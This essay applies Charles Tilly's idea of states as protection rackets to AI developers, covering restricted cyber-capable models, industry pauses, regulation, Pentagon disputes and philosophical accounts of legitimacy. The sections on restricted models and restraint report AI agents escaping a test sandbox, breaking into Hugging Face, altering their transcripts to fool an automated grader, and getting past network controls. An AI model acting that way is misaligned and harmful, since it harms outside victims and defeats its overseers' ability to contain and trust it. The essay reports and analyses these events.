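Early studies do not show AI replacing workers on a wide scale. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, studied Danish workers in eleven occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect. Many of the workers used chatbots, but this had almost no effect on their pay or hours. The data ended in 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer systems.

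Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a clearer effect on young Americans in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to other workers, while older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar decline. This suggests that companies may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff. Other changes in the technology industry could explain part of the decline, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it when they compared workers within the same firms.

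Evidence about average employment may also be a poor guide to bargaining power. Suppose AI replaces 90 percent of a country's workers, but the electricity supply still needs the other 10 percent. Those workers could shut the country down by striking, so rulers would still have to bargain with them. But rulers might offer high pay and legal protection only to the electricity workers, much as Britain's government had to satisfy its creditors before its poorer taxpayers. Everyone else would benefit only if the electricity workers bargained for them too. Tilly similarly thought that protection from arbitrary government depended partly on alliances between people who already had power and large groups who had little.

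### Chips, customers and citizens with AI

Owners of AI will still need things from other people. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment for printing them. Data centers also need enormous amounts of electricity. These bottlenecks could slow AI and give some companies, workers and governments considerable leverage, but they give most citizens very little. All of this leverage may disappear if robots can build the factories and power stations.

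Being customers also protects citizens less than it might seem. Suppose the government taxes an AI company 100 and gives the money to citizens, who spend it all on the company's products. If these cost 60 to make, the company ends up with 40, whereas it would have kept 100 without the tax. Wanting customers therefore gives the company no reason to support the payments. If it had no other buyers, it might have wasted its investment, but its owners could still use AI to produce what they wanted for themselves or trade with other owners.

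AI may also strengthen citizens. If it is cheap enough for anyone to run, people could use it to organize, check what officials are doing and produce more for themselves. Carvalho considered this possibility after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. He accepted that cheap AI could greatly weaken the leading AI companies, but pointed out that his argument about dependence does not require a monopoly. If every rich family and every government has its own AI workers, they may still not need anyone else's labor.

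Citizens with AI of their own might need the rich less in return, but they would still need land, energy and protection from violence. The state may also benefit more from AI than they do. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and that the systems helped suppress it. Cheaper surveillance raises C in the earlier calculation, so a ruler may stop bargaining even though he still needs his subjects' money. He can also use surveillance to learn how much they can pay without revolting.

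### Whether rights can outlast the need for people

Rich democracies already protect many people who neither work nor fight. For example, they spend heavily on pensioners, who can vote but could not cripple the economy with a strike. This is good evidence that rights do not depend on each person being useful, but weaker evidence that rights would survive if almost nobody were useful. Pensioners have working relatives, most workers expect to retire, and governments still need the cooperation of the rest of the population.

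Norway is the usual example of a country whose institutions survived a large new source of income. It was a stable democracy with an effective tax service before it found major oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. Drago and Laine also treat it as an exception to the resource curse. Andersen and Ross's result on oil fits this, since it concerns countries' chances of becoming democratic, not the collapse of established democracies. But oil did not replace Norwegian workers, soldiers or judges, so the government still needed nearly as much cooperation as before.

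Carvalho doubts that a moral commitment to democracy would be enough, because rich people may stop identifying with others once they no longer deal with them. Some rich people might still support equal rights out of conviction, and voters could pass laws on the ownership and use of AI while governments still depend on them. Whether those laws lasted would depend on who could enforce them. A court can order a government to hold an election, but if the police and army are machines that obey only the head of government, the judges will have no one to enforce the order.

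## What the account predicts about an actor consolidating control of AI

A leading AI developer could gain enough control over AI to stop needing most other people by outgrowing its rivals, and a government could do so by taking over the developers or directing their work. No developer commands an army, so Tilly's account fits a company only by analogy, with competition and lobbying in place of war. It fits a government more directly, because a government already has soldiers, police and tax collectors.

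Scholars have made parts of this comparison before. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, compare the owners of technology companies with early modern chartered companies such as the East India Company. They point out that the colonial companies had armies, while today's owners rely on the state. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, quote Tilly's slogan about war and the state, and argue that states and AI companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other.

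### Six predictions

Tilly's rulers wanted an advantage over their rivals, and much of what they built came from the need to pay for it. A developer that wants to stay ahead must pay for chips and electricity, so it depends on investors much as a king depended on lenders. It has a reason to look after the customers and investors who could hurt it most by leaving. It can justify its position by pointing to dangers that only a powerful developer can handle. It also gains if governments accept that position, since in Tilly's account an authority lasts partly because other authorities back it. These are inferences from Tilly's account, not predictions he made.

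| Prediction | What would fit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The main motive is advantage over rivals | It drops a safety commitment when competitors catch up | It gives up a lead that its rivals keep |
| It removes or absorbs rivals | A developer backs rules that only large firms can afford, or a government seizes a developer | A developer helps newcomers compete, or a government leaves the developers independent |
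| It ties itself to large capital | Investors get special influence or protection | It overrules its largest investors at a real cost to itself |
| It protects some clients first | Big customers get defensive tools before anyone else | Access depends on need |
| It stresses threats that justify its position | It recommends remedies that it sells or controls | It publicizes its own failures and accepts remedies that restrict it |
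| It seeks recognition from other authorities | It asks for an official role or a license | It stays out of rule making |

Some of these tests are much weaker than others, because every company wants investors and an edge over its competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* puts the banks' fees at $550 million. The public offering fits the prediction about capital, but so would any other successful company's. Government support for an AI company is also weak evidence, since it could be ordinary industrial policy. In January 2025, as Atal and colleagues recount, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched a $500 billion project at the White House to supply the United States' allies with AI and chips.

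A change Anthropic made in February 2026 is better evidence about motive. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the first prediction, but a developer that cared only about safety might do the same if it thought its rivals were more reckless.

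### Restricted models and runaway agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Fortune, 2026) and that it wanted to give defenders time to prepare. It gave partners access through Project Glasswing. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, count 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organizations.

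OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The danger was already real by then. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI ran the models without their usual safety filters, inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents also altered transcripts of their activities to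 try to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

### The four questions applied to AI developers

The first question about a protector is whether the threat is real, and here it is. Platformer called the Hugging Face breach the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. The size of the threat is less certain. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that people in the industry had told him Mythos was good and useful but "not magical". Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that the breach was a security test that did its job by exposing a failure. But the test also harmed Hugging Face, which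 had not agreed to take part.

Developers control some dangers more than others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI controlled whether that attack could happen. It has less control over criminals who misuse its models and hardly any over models that Chinese companies release. Together, the developers create most of the danger that each of them guards against, like the Russian gangs that each protected businesses from other gangs.

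A developer could reply that the danger would arrive anyway. Suppose its model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and freely available models will find the same flaws four months later. If its partners repair 700 by then, attackers will find only 300 still open. If the developer had never built the model, attackers would have found all 1,000 on the same date. In this example, the developer is a legitimate protector. But if competition with this developer made the other models arrive a year sooner, it also brought the danger forward by a year. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the developer, which is as hard to observe here as the equivalent counterfactual was for Francis I.

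So far, the price of Anthropic's protection has been low for those who receive it. Carvão (2026) reports in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that Anthropic backed Glasswing with $100 million in usage credits. But credits run out, and a company may charge little at first to win customers. In August, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and asked governments to fund cyber defense. Jon Stokes, a software founder quoted in The Blaze's *Big AI broke the internet* (2026), thought the developers should supply their best models for this work at cost or below.

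Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, objects to the price and says that open models let small businesses innovate without "paying tribute" to a few companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses between 2021 and 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion, so the company as a whole was not yet making the profit that Lane called tribute. A particular customer may still be overpaying, because much of the spending went on building new models and not on protecting anyone.

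Customers who refuse to buy AI can still be attacked with it. A hospital that never uses AI, for example, still has computers that somebody else's AI can break into. In the Hugging Face case, the victim wanted protection but couldn't buy it. Schneier reports that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models refused to help analyze the attack, because the companies limit what those models will do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Most victims of a racket have no such alternative. A law that banned models like GLM-5.2, or required everyone to use approved ones, would bring the developers closer to Tilly's racketeer.

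### Who got protection first

Glasswing's partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which fits the prediction that a protector looks after some clients before others. Scorah and Petras consider Anthropic's warning "laudable, and warranted", but object that Glasswing included no labor union or group that works to hold AI companies accountable. Madhavi Singh, in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, warns that without oversight such a consortium could become a front for an illegal cartel. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues more broadly against letting the episode concentrate control.

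Starting with large companies also made good technical sense, because when Google repairs a browser, everyone who uses it is safer. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, considered it sensible to give the makers of the most widely used software early access for this reason. He worried more about software little known outside its industry, such as the programs that run factories, medical devices and regional banks. Mythos was probably worst at finding flaws in such software, but an attacker who knew the field could use it to find them.

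A protection rent would also require the partners to gain an advantage over competitors who stayed exposed. A bank that learned of a flaw in its own systems weeks before a rival bank did would have such an advantage, but a bank whose browser vendor fixed the browser for everyone would not. Anthropic has since widened access, and said it meant to include more organizations in the United States and abroad and to give many more of them Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. If hospitals and water companies get this help on the same terms as Amazon, the prediction will look much weaker.

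### Evidence of restraint

A developer interested only in beating its rivals would not willingly stop training. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September an agent in a training run got past network controls and queried an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

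These decisions probably cost the companies a lot of money, but they also protected the companies. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first obtained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Any business would hesitate to sell a product that had broken into its own systems. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies were not pursuing advantage recklessly, but weaker evidence that they were concerned for the public.

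Published reports of failures also fit badly with racketeering, since a racketeer gains when people blame someone else for the danger. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and the research organizations METR and Redwood published their own. But *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that we know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents hit an outsider. The dates are consistent with this, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days later. It revealed more than a company trying to hide its role would reveal, though OpenAI's embarrassment may have made silence look riskier.

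Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes protesters who marched on AI companies to demand a formal pledge to pause if everyone else did. Before the summer, companies or their chief executives had often said something similar informally but never followed up. In September, Amodei proposed that developers slow down together and give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

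Amodei's November proposals went further. As Hot Air summarizes them, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, and the government could block training as well as release if the risk was unacceptable. He also wanted a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He was asking for an authority that could close his own company's main line of business. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept supporting the bill after someone added a provision that hurt it more than its rivals.

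### Who has called it a racket

In April, Scoop's *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge* said of Anthropic, "They manufacture the danger and the cure." This nearly matches Tilly's definition of a racketeer, who also charges for the protection. In November the social theorist Alberto Toscano used the word itself in the title of an In These Times article, which accuses the AI industry of holding the public for ransom as opposition to data centers grows. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that JB Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the August letter. He objected that technology companies had fought regulation for years and were now asking for help with "the dangers they helped create".

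Other critics have also accused the developers of forming a cartel. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law before they could form one. Doctorow (2026) argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that AI companies have no good way to keep customers from leaving, so they would gain from eliminating the competition. He develops the point in another column, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026). In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers letting the people building AI decide how society governs them a more immediate danger.

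A cartel, like a monopoly, is not necessarily a racket. Competitors who agree to slow down and raise prices are a cartel even if their product is harmless. An agreement to slow down could reduce the danger while increasing the members' profits. So even if critics show that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic commercially, the danger could still be real and the plan could still reduce it.

Few people have answered the racket comparison directly, but they have argued over the charge of self-interest. The politician Rahm Emanuel defended the developers by saying that no industry had ever asked for regulation. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) replied that American railroads did so in the nineteenth century to guarantee their profits. Several critics concede part of the developers' case. Townhall allows that the companies' fears may be sincere, and The American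 Conservative that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, accepts that the risks are real. But it notes that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that governments and others have long used threats, some of them real, to take away people's freedoms.

### Concern, commerce and regulatory advantage

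Three explanations could account for most of what the developers did in 2026. They may be sincerely worried. They may be behaving like ordinary companies, which fix dangerous products and advertise powerful ones. Or they may want rules that keep competitors out. RedState adds a fourth, that they hope a special relationship with the government would shield them from lawsuits.

An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose we start with even odds on whether a company is motivated by sincere concern or regulatory advantage. Both kinds of company would probably call for regulation, so the call leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose a sincere company has a 40 percent chance of accepting a large cost that its rivals avoid, and an advantage seeker only 10 percent. If the company accepts such a cost, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor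 of sincerity. Suppose also that a sincere company has a 50 percent chance of leaving legal liability out of its proposals, and an advantage seeker 90 percent. If the company also leaves liability out, the odds fall to about 2.2 to 1. Other people will choose different numbers, but the same kinds of facts would help them decide.

Liability matters because its costs are distributed differently from those of audits. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and 40 percent at one that earns $50 million. Damages rise with the harm a product does, so a large developer would usually pay the most. Townhall points out that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but he did call for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies". A startup that did not train frontier models would presumably escape the audits, so we will learn more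 from where lawmakers set the threshold than from the general principle.

A company worried mainly about safety should be happy to let someone else choose and pay its evaluators. According to The American Conservative, the evaluator METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Neither arrangement proves that the evaluators are biased. Amodei's November plan allows testing by government agencies or government-licensed organizations, which could be an improvement if Anthropic has no say in the licensing.

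His record somewhat suggests that he is sincere. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI in biology and cybersecurity, and asked for testing and audits. That was long before Anthropic's stock offering, so he probably didn't invent the concern for it. He could still have been seeking a regulatory advantage, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023.

Open models may provide the clearest test of whether closed developers support restrictions out of concern about danger or for commercial advantage. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Concern is a good explanation if closed developers support restrictions only on open models that have shown a dangerous capability, but advantage is a better one if they support restrictions whatever the tests find. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open models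 to protect its own business, but someone who believed that a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is public would have reason to do the same.

Ordinary commerce is harder to separate from the other two because it predicts some of the same behavior as each. A company that only wanted to sell safe products would test them and delay the unsafe ones. It would not particularly want a law that bound its competitors, and it would not turn against a law for exempting newcomers.

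In Tilly's account these motives matter less than one might expect, because sincere developers could consolidate an industry without intending to, just as his rulers built states without intending to. If careful rules leave only two companies able to train frontier models, those two will hold the same position as if they had conspired to get it. Some officials may even prefer to have so few companies. PJ Media repeats the investor Marc Andreessen's account of meetings in Washington during the Biden administration, where officials told him that AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies working closely with the government". Andreessen was paraphrasing some of the conversation, and he invests in the startups that such a policy would hurt.

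### Who holds the coercive power

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth $200 million and became the first developer with AI models in classified military operations. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Leavy (2026) reports that the following February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until a Friday evening to drop these restrictions. If he refused, the government would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Officials also discussed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in an emergency.

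The deadline passed without an agreement. The administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to OpenAI. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they did not "get to weigh in" on which military operations were good or bad, according to a transcript that Techdirt quotes. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote in an essay that Asia Times republished that strict enforcement of the label could have put Anthropic out of business by cutting it off from suppliers such as Nvidia and Google.

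This resembles state making in Tilly's narrow sense. The Pentagon first offered money, as a king might offer a baron a pension, and then threatened something like a siege. Smith defended the government's underlying claim, though not its methods. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, no state can let a private company keep it, and a world that allowed this would belong to a few "warlords". He saw only two options, submitting to the nation-state or overthrowing it. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, had already answered part of this argument. He agreed that companies probably should not set such terms for the military, but said the government could have canceled the contract instead.

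Events so far look more like a negotiation than either of Smith's options. Anthropic and the military resumed talks within about a week. Littlejohn reports in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* that courts have split over the dispute and litigation continues. He thinks the technology has advanced so fast that the government now needs Anthropic more than Anthropic needs the government.

An episode in June suggests that this is only half right. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tipped off the government. Techdirt reports that Anthropic shut off access to both models late on a Friday. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse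 the decision because it took useful tools away from defenders. The government did not need soldiers to make Anthropic comply, but it could not make the models safer by prohibiting them, and the security leaders who objected were among the people it was supposed to protect. Coercion had similar limits for kings, who could imprison their bankers but still needed loans.

The White House accord of September 29 is a weaker test of government power. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The companies gained official recognition, consistent with the sixth prediction. They also remained independent, which counts against the idea that the government was absorbing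 them. But the government's restraint may mean little, because it had already shown with the June export controls that it could stop a release without an accord.

Leavy compares AI companies to privateers, whom the crown tolerated until it had its own navy. If he is right, we should expect the government to start training its own frontier models and lose interest in bargaining with developers. But a developer would gain coercive power if the armed forces came to depend on a model that only it could maintain. At present the Pentagon can replace Anthropic with OpenAI or xAI, much as a king with several lenders could risk quarrelling with one of them. With only one possible supplier, the government would be more like the kings who could not fight without their lords' armies.

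## Can a protector that creates the danger rule legitimately?

People call authority "legitimate" both when others accept it in practice and when the person who holds it is entitled to it. Everyone may obey a gang leader who has no right to give orders, while a judge may have that right even if nobody enforces the rulings. Racketeers often win acceptance, but it is much harder to show that one could become entitled to rule.

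### Legitimacy as a fact and as a right

Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he named three grounds on which people accept a ruler: long tradition, the ruler's personal charisma and the legality of his office. He thought fear, hope of reward and ordinary interests also did a great deal to make people obey. *Politics as a Vocation* describes the state as resting on legitimate violence, meaning violence "considered to be legitimate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that belief in a social order's legitimacy made it more stable than self-interest or habit could.

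The survey of Congolese villages measured legitimacy in Weber's sense, which is whether people regard a group as legitimate. Households considered village militias far more legitimate than external armed groups, but this does not show whether any of these groups had a right to collect taxes.

Tilly preferred Arthur Stinchcombe's account of legitimacy, in which the people under an authority are "not usually as important as other power-holders". On this account, a landlord's eviction notice is legitimate if a court will probably uphold it and the police will carry it out, whatever the tenant thinks. Tilly added that other authorities are much more likely to back someone who controls substantial force, because they fear retaliation and want stability. A successful racketeer will therefore tend to become more legitimate in Stinchcombe's sense as he becomes stronger.

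A ruler can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Somaliland governed itself for decades and held competitive elections while no other state recognized it. Many dictators have had recognition from other states but not the consent of the people they ruled.

Tilly called the authority of racketeer governments a question "of fact and of ethics", but he answered only the factual part. He wrote that a moral principle or the assent of the governed might justify a government's monopoly of force, and might even help explain it, but would not change the fact that governments tend to monopolize force. He could describe states as protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy without contradicting himself, because legitimacy in Stinchcombe's sense means the support of other authorities and leaves open whether anyone ought to obey.

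The philosopher A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defined a state's legitimacy as its exclusive moral right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply and to use coercion if they don't. He rejected definitions based on subjects' beliefs, because they would let a government become legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, or merely because its subjects were very foolish.

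Some philosophers use a weaker idea of a right to rule. Simmons notes in *Political Obligation and Authority* that they separate a government's authority from its subjects' obligation to obey. On this view, a government may be permitted to use force even if nobody owes it obedience. A lifeguard, for example, may drag a panicking swimmer out of the sea, but this does not entitle her to give him orders the next day. Likewise, a protector might be justified in using force against a danger without having a right to govern the people it protects.

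### The argument against such a protector

The case against a protector who created the danger has three premises:

1. His claim to rule rests on people's need for his protection.
2. He wrongfully produced that need.
3. Nobody gains a right to rule people by wrongfully producing their need for protection.

If all three are true, the need for protection gives him no right to rule, though he could still have one for some other reason.

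Many governments can justify their rule on grounds other than protection. An elected government that blunders into a war can still point to the election and to the other services it provides. We can test how much a claim to rule depends on a danger by imagining that the danger is gone. The elected government would still have its voters and its courts, but the neighborhood mobster would have no protection to sell and no other basis for his claim.

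The word "wrongfully" is necessary because people sometimes create a need for protection and gain authority by doing so. Parents bring a helpless child into the world and then have the right to decide when he goes to bed. Tilly's short definition of a racketeer, someone who creates a threat and charges for reducing it, does not mention wrongdoing. Suppose a country shelters refugees from a neighboring tyrant, the tyrant threatens to invade in response, and the country taxes its citizens to pay for defense. The country partly fits Tilly's definition, but it has done nothing wrong, so this argument gives its citizens no reason to reject its authority.

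Courts apply something like the last premise to property. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, even though the will was valid. It held that nobody should profit from his own wrong. A protector that gained the right to rule a country by creating the danger would profit far more from its wrong than Palmer would have from his inheritance.

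The premise may seem too strong in an emergency. Suppose a careless driver hits a cyclist on a remote road and is the only person there who knows first aid. If he tells his passengers to keep the cyclist's leg still, they should do it. But his authority comes from his knowledge. A passing nurse would have just as much authority, and his ends when the ambulance arrives.

The driver's fault gives him a duty to help the cyclist, who may refuse the help and certainly doesn't owe a fee for it. People who cause damage owe their victims repair, whereas a right to govern means that subjects owe the ruler obedience. So when a protector admits that he helped create a danger, he gives a good reason why he should work to reduce it, but his admission doesn't give anyone a reason to obey him.

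### A fire brigade that sets fires

Suppose a town has 10 accidental fires a year. Its private fire brigade secretly sets another 20, puts out all 30 and charges the town $300,000. The frightened residents also let the fire chief decide who may build houses and where.

The argument applies fully to the 20 fires the brigade set. The other 10 would have happened anyway, so putting them out is a real service, and $100,000 would be a fair charge for it if every fire costs the same to fight. A resident should also obey an order to leave a burning building, whoever lit the fire. But the chief's power over construction depends mostly on fear that he created, and he would lose it if the residents knew this.

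The town can dismiss the brigade as soon as it finds another. If there is no other, the town may sensibly keep the old one for a year under close supervision. But that would be the town's decision, and the brigade would have no right to insist on it.

John Orr, a fire captain and arson investigator in Glendale, California, set fires himself. Juries convicted him of arson and of murdering four people who died in one of the fires. The Glendale fire department kept its authority to fight fires. Investigators from outside the department could examine the evidence against Orr, and a court could send him to prison.

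### Hobbes and the promise made in fear

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people could create a sovereign by agreeing among themselves or by promising to obey someone who threatened them, and that both kinds were equally legitimate. In *Leviathan* (1651) he pointed out that people who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, just as people who submit to a conqueror do so because they fear him. If fear canceled promises, Hobbes argued, nobody would have a duty to obey any government. He also thought nothing could be unjust until a common power existed to make laws, so a conqueror who frightened people with no government could not have wronged them.

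But it matters who causes the fear. A shopkeeper who hires a guard because he is afraid of burglars has to pay him. If the guard got the job by threatening to burn down the shop, most courts would release the shopkeeper from the contract. Hobbes treated these fears alike, but the second guard is a racketeer because he caused the shopkeeper's fear himself.

Hobbes also thought subjects owed obedience only as long as the sovereign could protect them, since nobody can give up the right to preserve his own life. A conqueror who ends the fighting may satisfy this condition, but a racketeer who maintains the danger so that people keep paying him has a weaker claim, because his subjects still face the danger they submitted to him to escape.

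The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, started from the same problem as Hobbes. He called the securing of order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first" political question, because people must answer it before they can deal with any other. But a state that terrorizes people becomes part of the problem it was meant to solve. Williams therefore thought that a state must offer everyone it claims authority over a justification beyond its ability to win a fight. He called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

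Williams's example of rulers who made no such claim is ancient Sparta, where officials at one time renewed a declaration of war on the helots, an enslaved population, whenever they took office. When the helots revolted, they were simply fighting back. A modern government that calls people its subjects but barely protects them cannot openly treat them as enemies like this, and it also cannot give them a reason not to revolt.

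Williams held that subjects' acceptance of a ruler's justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He admitted that it is hard to decide what "produced by" should cover. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes one way to decide, which is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers without being subject to force. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle is a test of knowledge and belief, which fits badly with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political life itself.

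A racketeer could pass some versions of this test without deceiving or threatening anyone directly. If he secretly arms bandits, nearby villagers are right to think they need protection, and they might accept him willingly. One could extend Williams's principle to cover acceptance that depends on a danger the ruler wrongfully produced. We would then ask whether the villagers would still want him in charge if they knew he had armed the bandits and they had someone else to turn to.

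### When people do better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority exists to serve the people under it, a view he called the service conception. He thought the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him if he accepted the authority's orders than if he relied on his own judgment. For example, drivers have good reason to avoid collisions, and they will usually avoid more of them by obeying a police officer who can see the whole junction than by each deciding when to go.

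A racketeer seems to pass Raz's test for legitimate authority. Suppose villagers lose 40 sacks of grain a year to bandits if each household defends itself, but only 10 if they all follow a captain's orders. They have strong reasons to protect their food, so the captain appears to have authority over the village's defense. Now suppose the captain armed the bandits himself, and the villagers lost only 5 sacks a year before he did. He still passes, because the test compares obeying him with ignoring him in the villagers' current situation. If he arms more bandits, so that the villagers would lose 80 sacks if they ignored him and 20 if they obeyed, he passes by a wider margin.

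A defender of Raz could reply that the villagers also have reasons to stop the captain from arming bandits. If they could depose him together and go back to losing 5 sacks, obeying him would not be the best way to act on their reasons. The test also applies to one matter at a time, so a captain who is good at defense gains no authority over marriages or the price of bread. Raz later added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

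Under these replies, the captain's authority covers only orders that help the villagers, and it lasts only while they have no better way to defend themselves. The careless driver had roughly the same authority at the roadside. Raz's test also does not determine which of several capable protectors should be in charge. If two captains could each reduce the losses to 10 sacks, both would pass, but the villagers would have good reason to prefer the one who had not armed the bandits.

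### An old state with violent origins

Most states began with some violence, so if a bad origin disqualified a government forever, almost no government would be legitimate. New Zealand's government, for example, has admitted a wrong of this kind. In July 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato region, where Māori tribes supported a king of their own. The governor, George Grey, claimed that Māori were planning to attack the settlers in Auckland. The colonial government then confiscated about 1.2 million acres of land.

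In 1989 New Zealand's Court of Appeal barred the government from disposing of its coal interests in the region until it had protected the tribes' claims. Six years later the Crown apologized for the invasion, acknowledged that it had unfairly labeled the Waikato tribes rebels, and agreed to a settlement of land and money worth NZ$170 million.

The argument against a protector who creates the danger fits New Zealand's government of 1863 well. It is much weaker against the present government, because few of the dangers New Zealanders now need protection from go back to Grey's invasion. Today's judges took no part in the invasion, and abolishing their courts would hurt the victims' descendants along with everyone else.

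Simmons would say that this shows only that the courts are worth having. He compares a state to a business, which may be honest, efficient and useful without gaining a right to have you as its customer. Someone who does you unrequested favors doesn't gain a right to direct you either. In his view, a just state usually deserves some support and nobody should undermine it, but it has a right to rule a particular person only if that person freely gave informed consent. Even a state that only protected people would lack this right if it had imposed itself on them by force.

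Very few people have ever consented to their government in this way, and Simmons accepts that existing states therefore lack the right they claim. Immanuel Kant thought consent was unnecessary. He argued that people who live near one another cannot enjoy their rights securely without a common law, so each has a duty to join a state. Simmons replies that this does not explain why anyone must obey the particular state that claims him, or how a peaceful person who refuses to join harms others who are already secure.

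Even if Kant was right, his argument would do little to justify a racketeer's rule. The need for law that he described exists wherever people live side by side, so no ruler has to create it. His argument may justify having courts in the Waikato without justifying the invasion.

Williams thought that legitimacy was a matter of degree and that there was little use in criticizing past societies for their failings. He would mainly ask whether the government can now justify its power to the people it claims as subjects. A court that can rule against the government over land it once seized helps the government justify that power. The 1995 settlement also made amends, and the tribes could accept it without agreeing that the Crown had a right to govern them.

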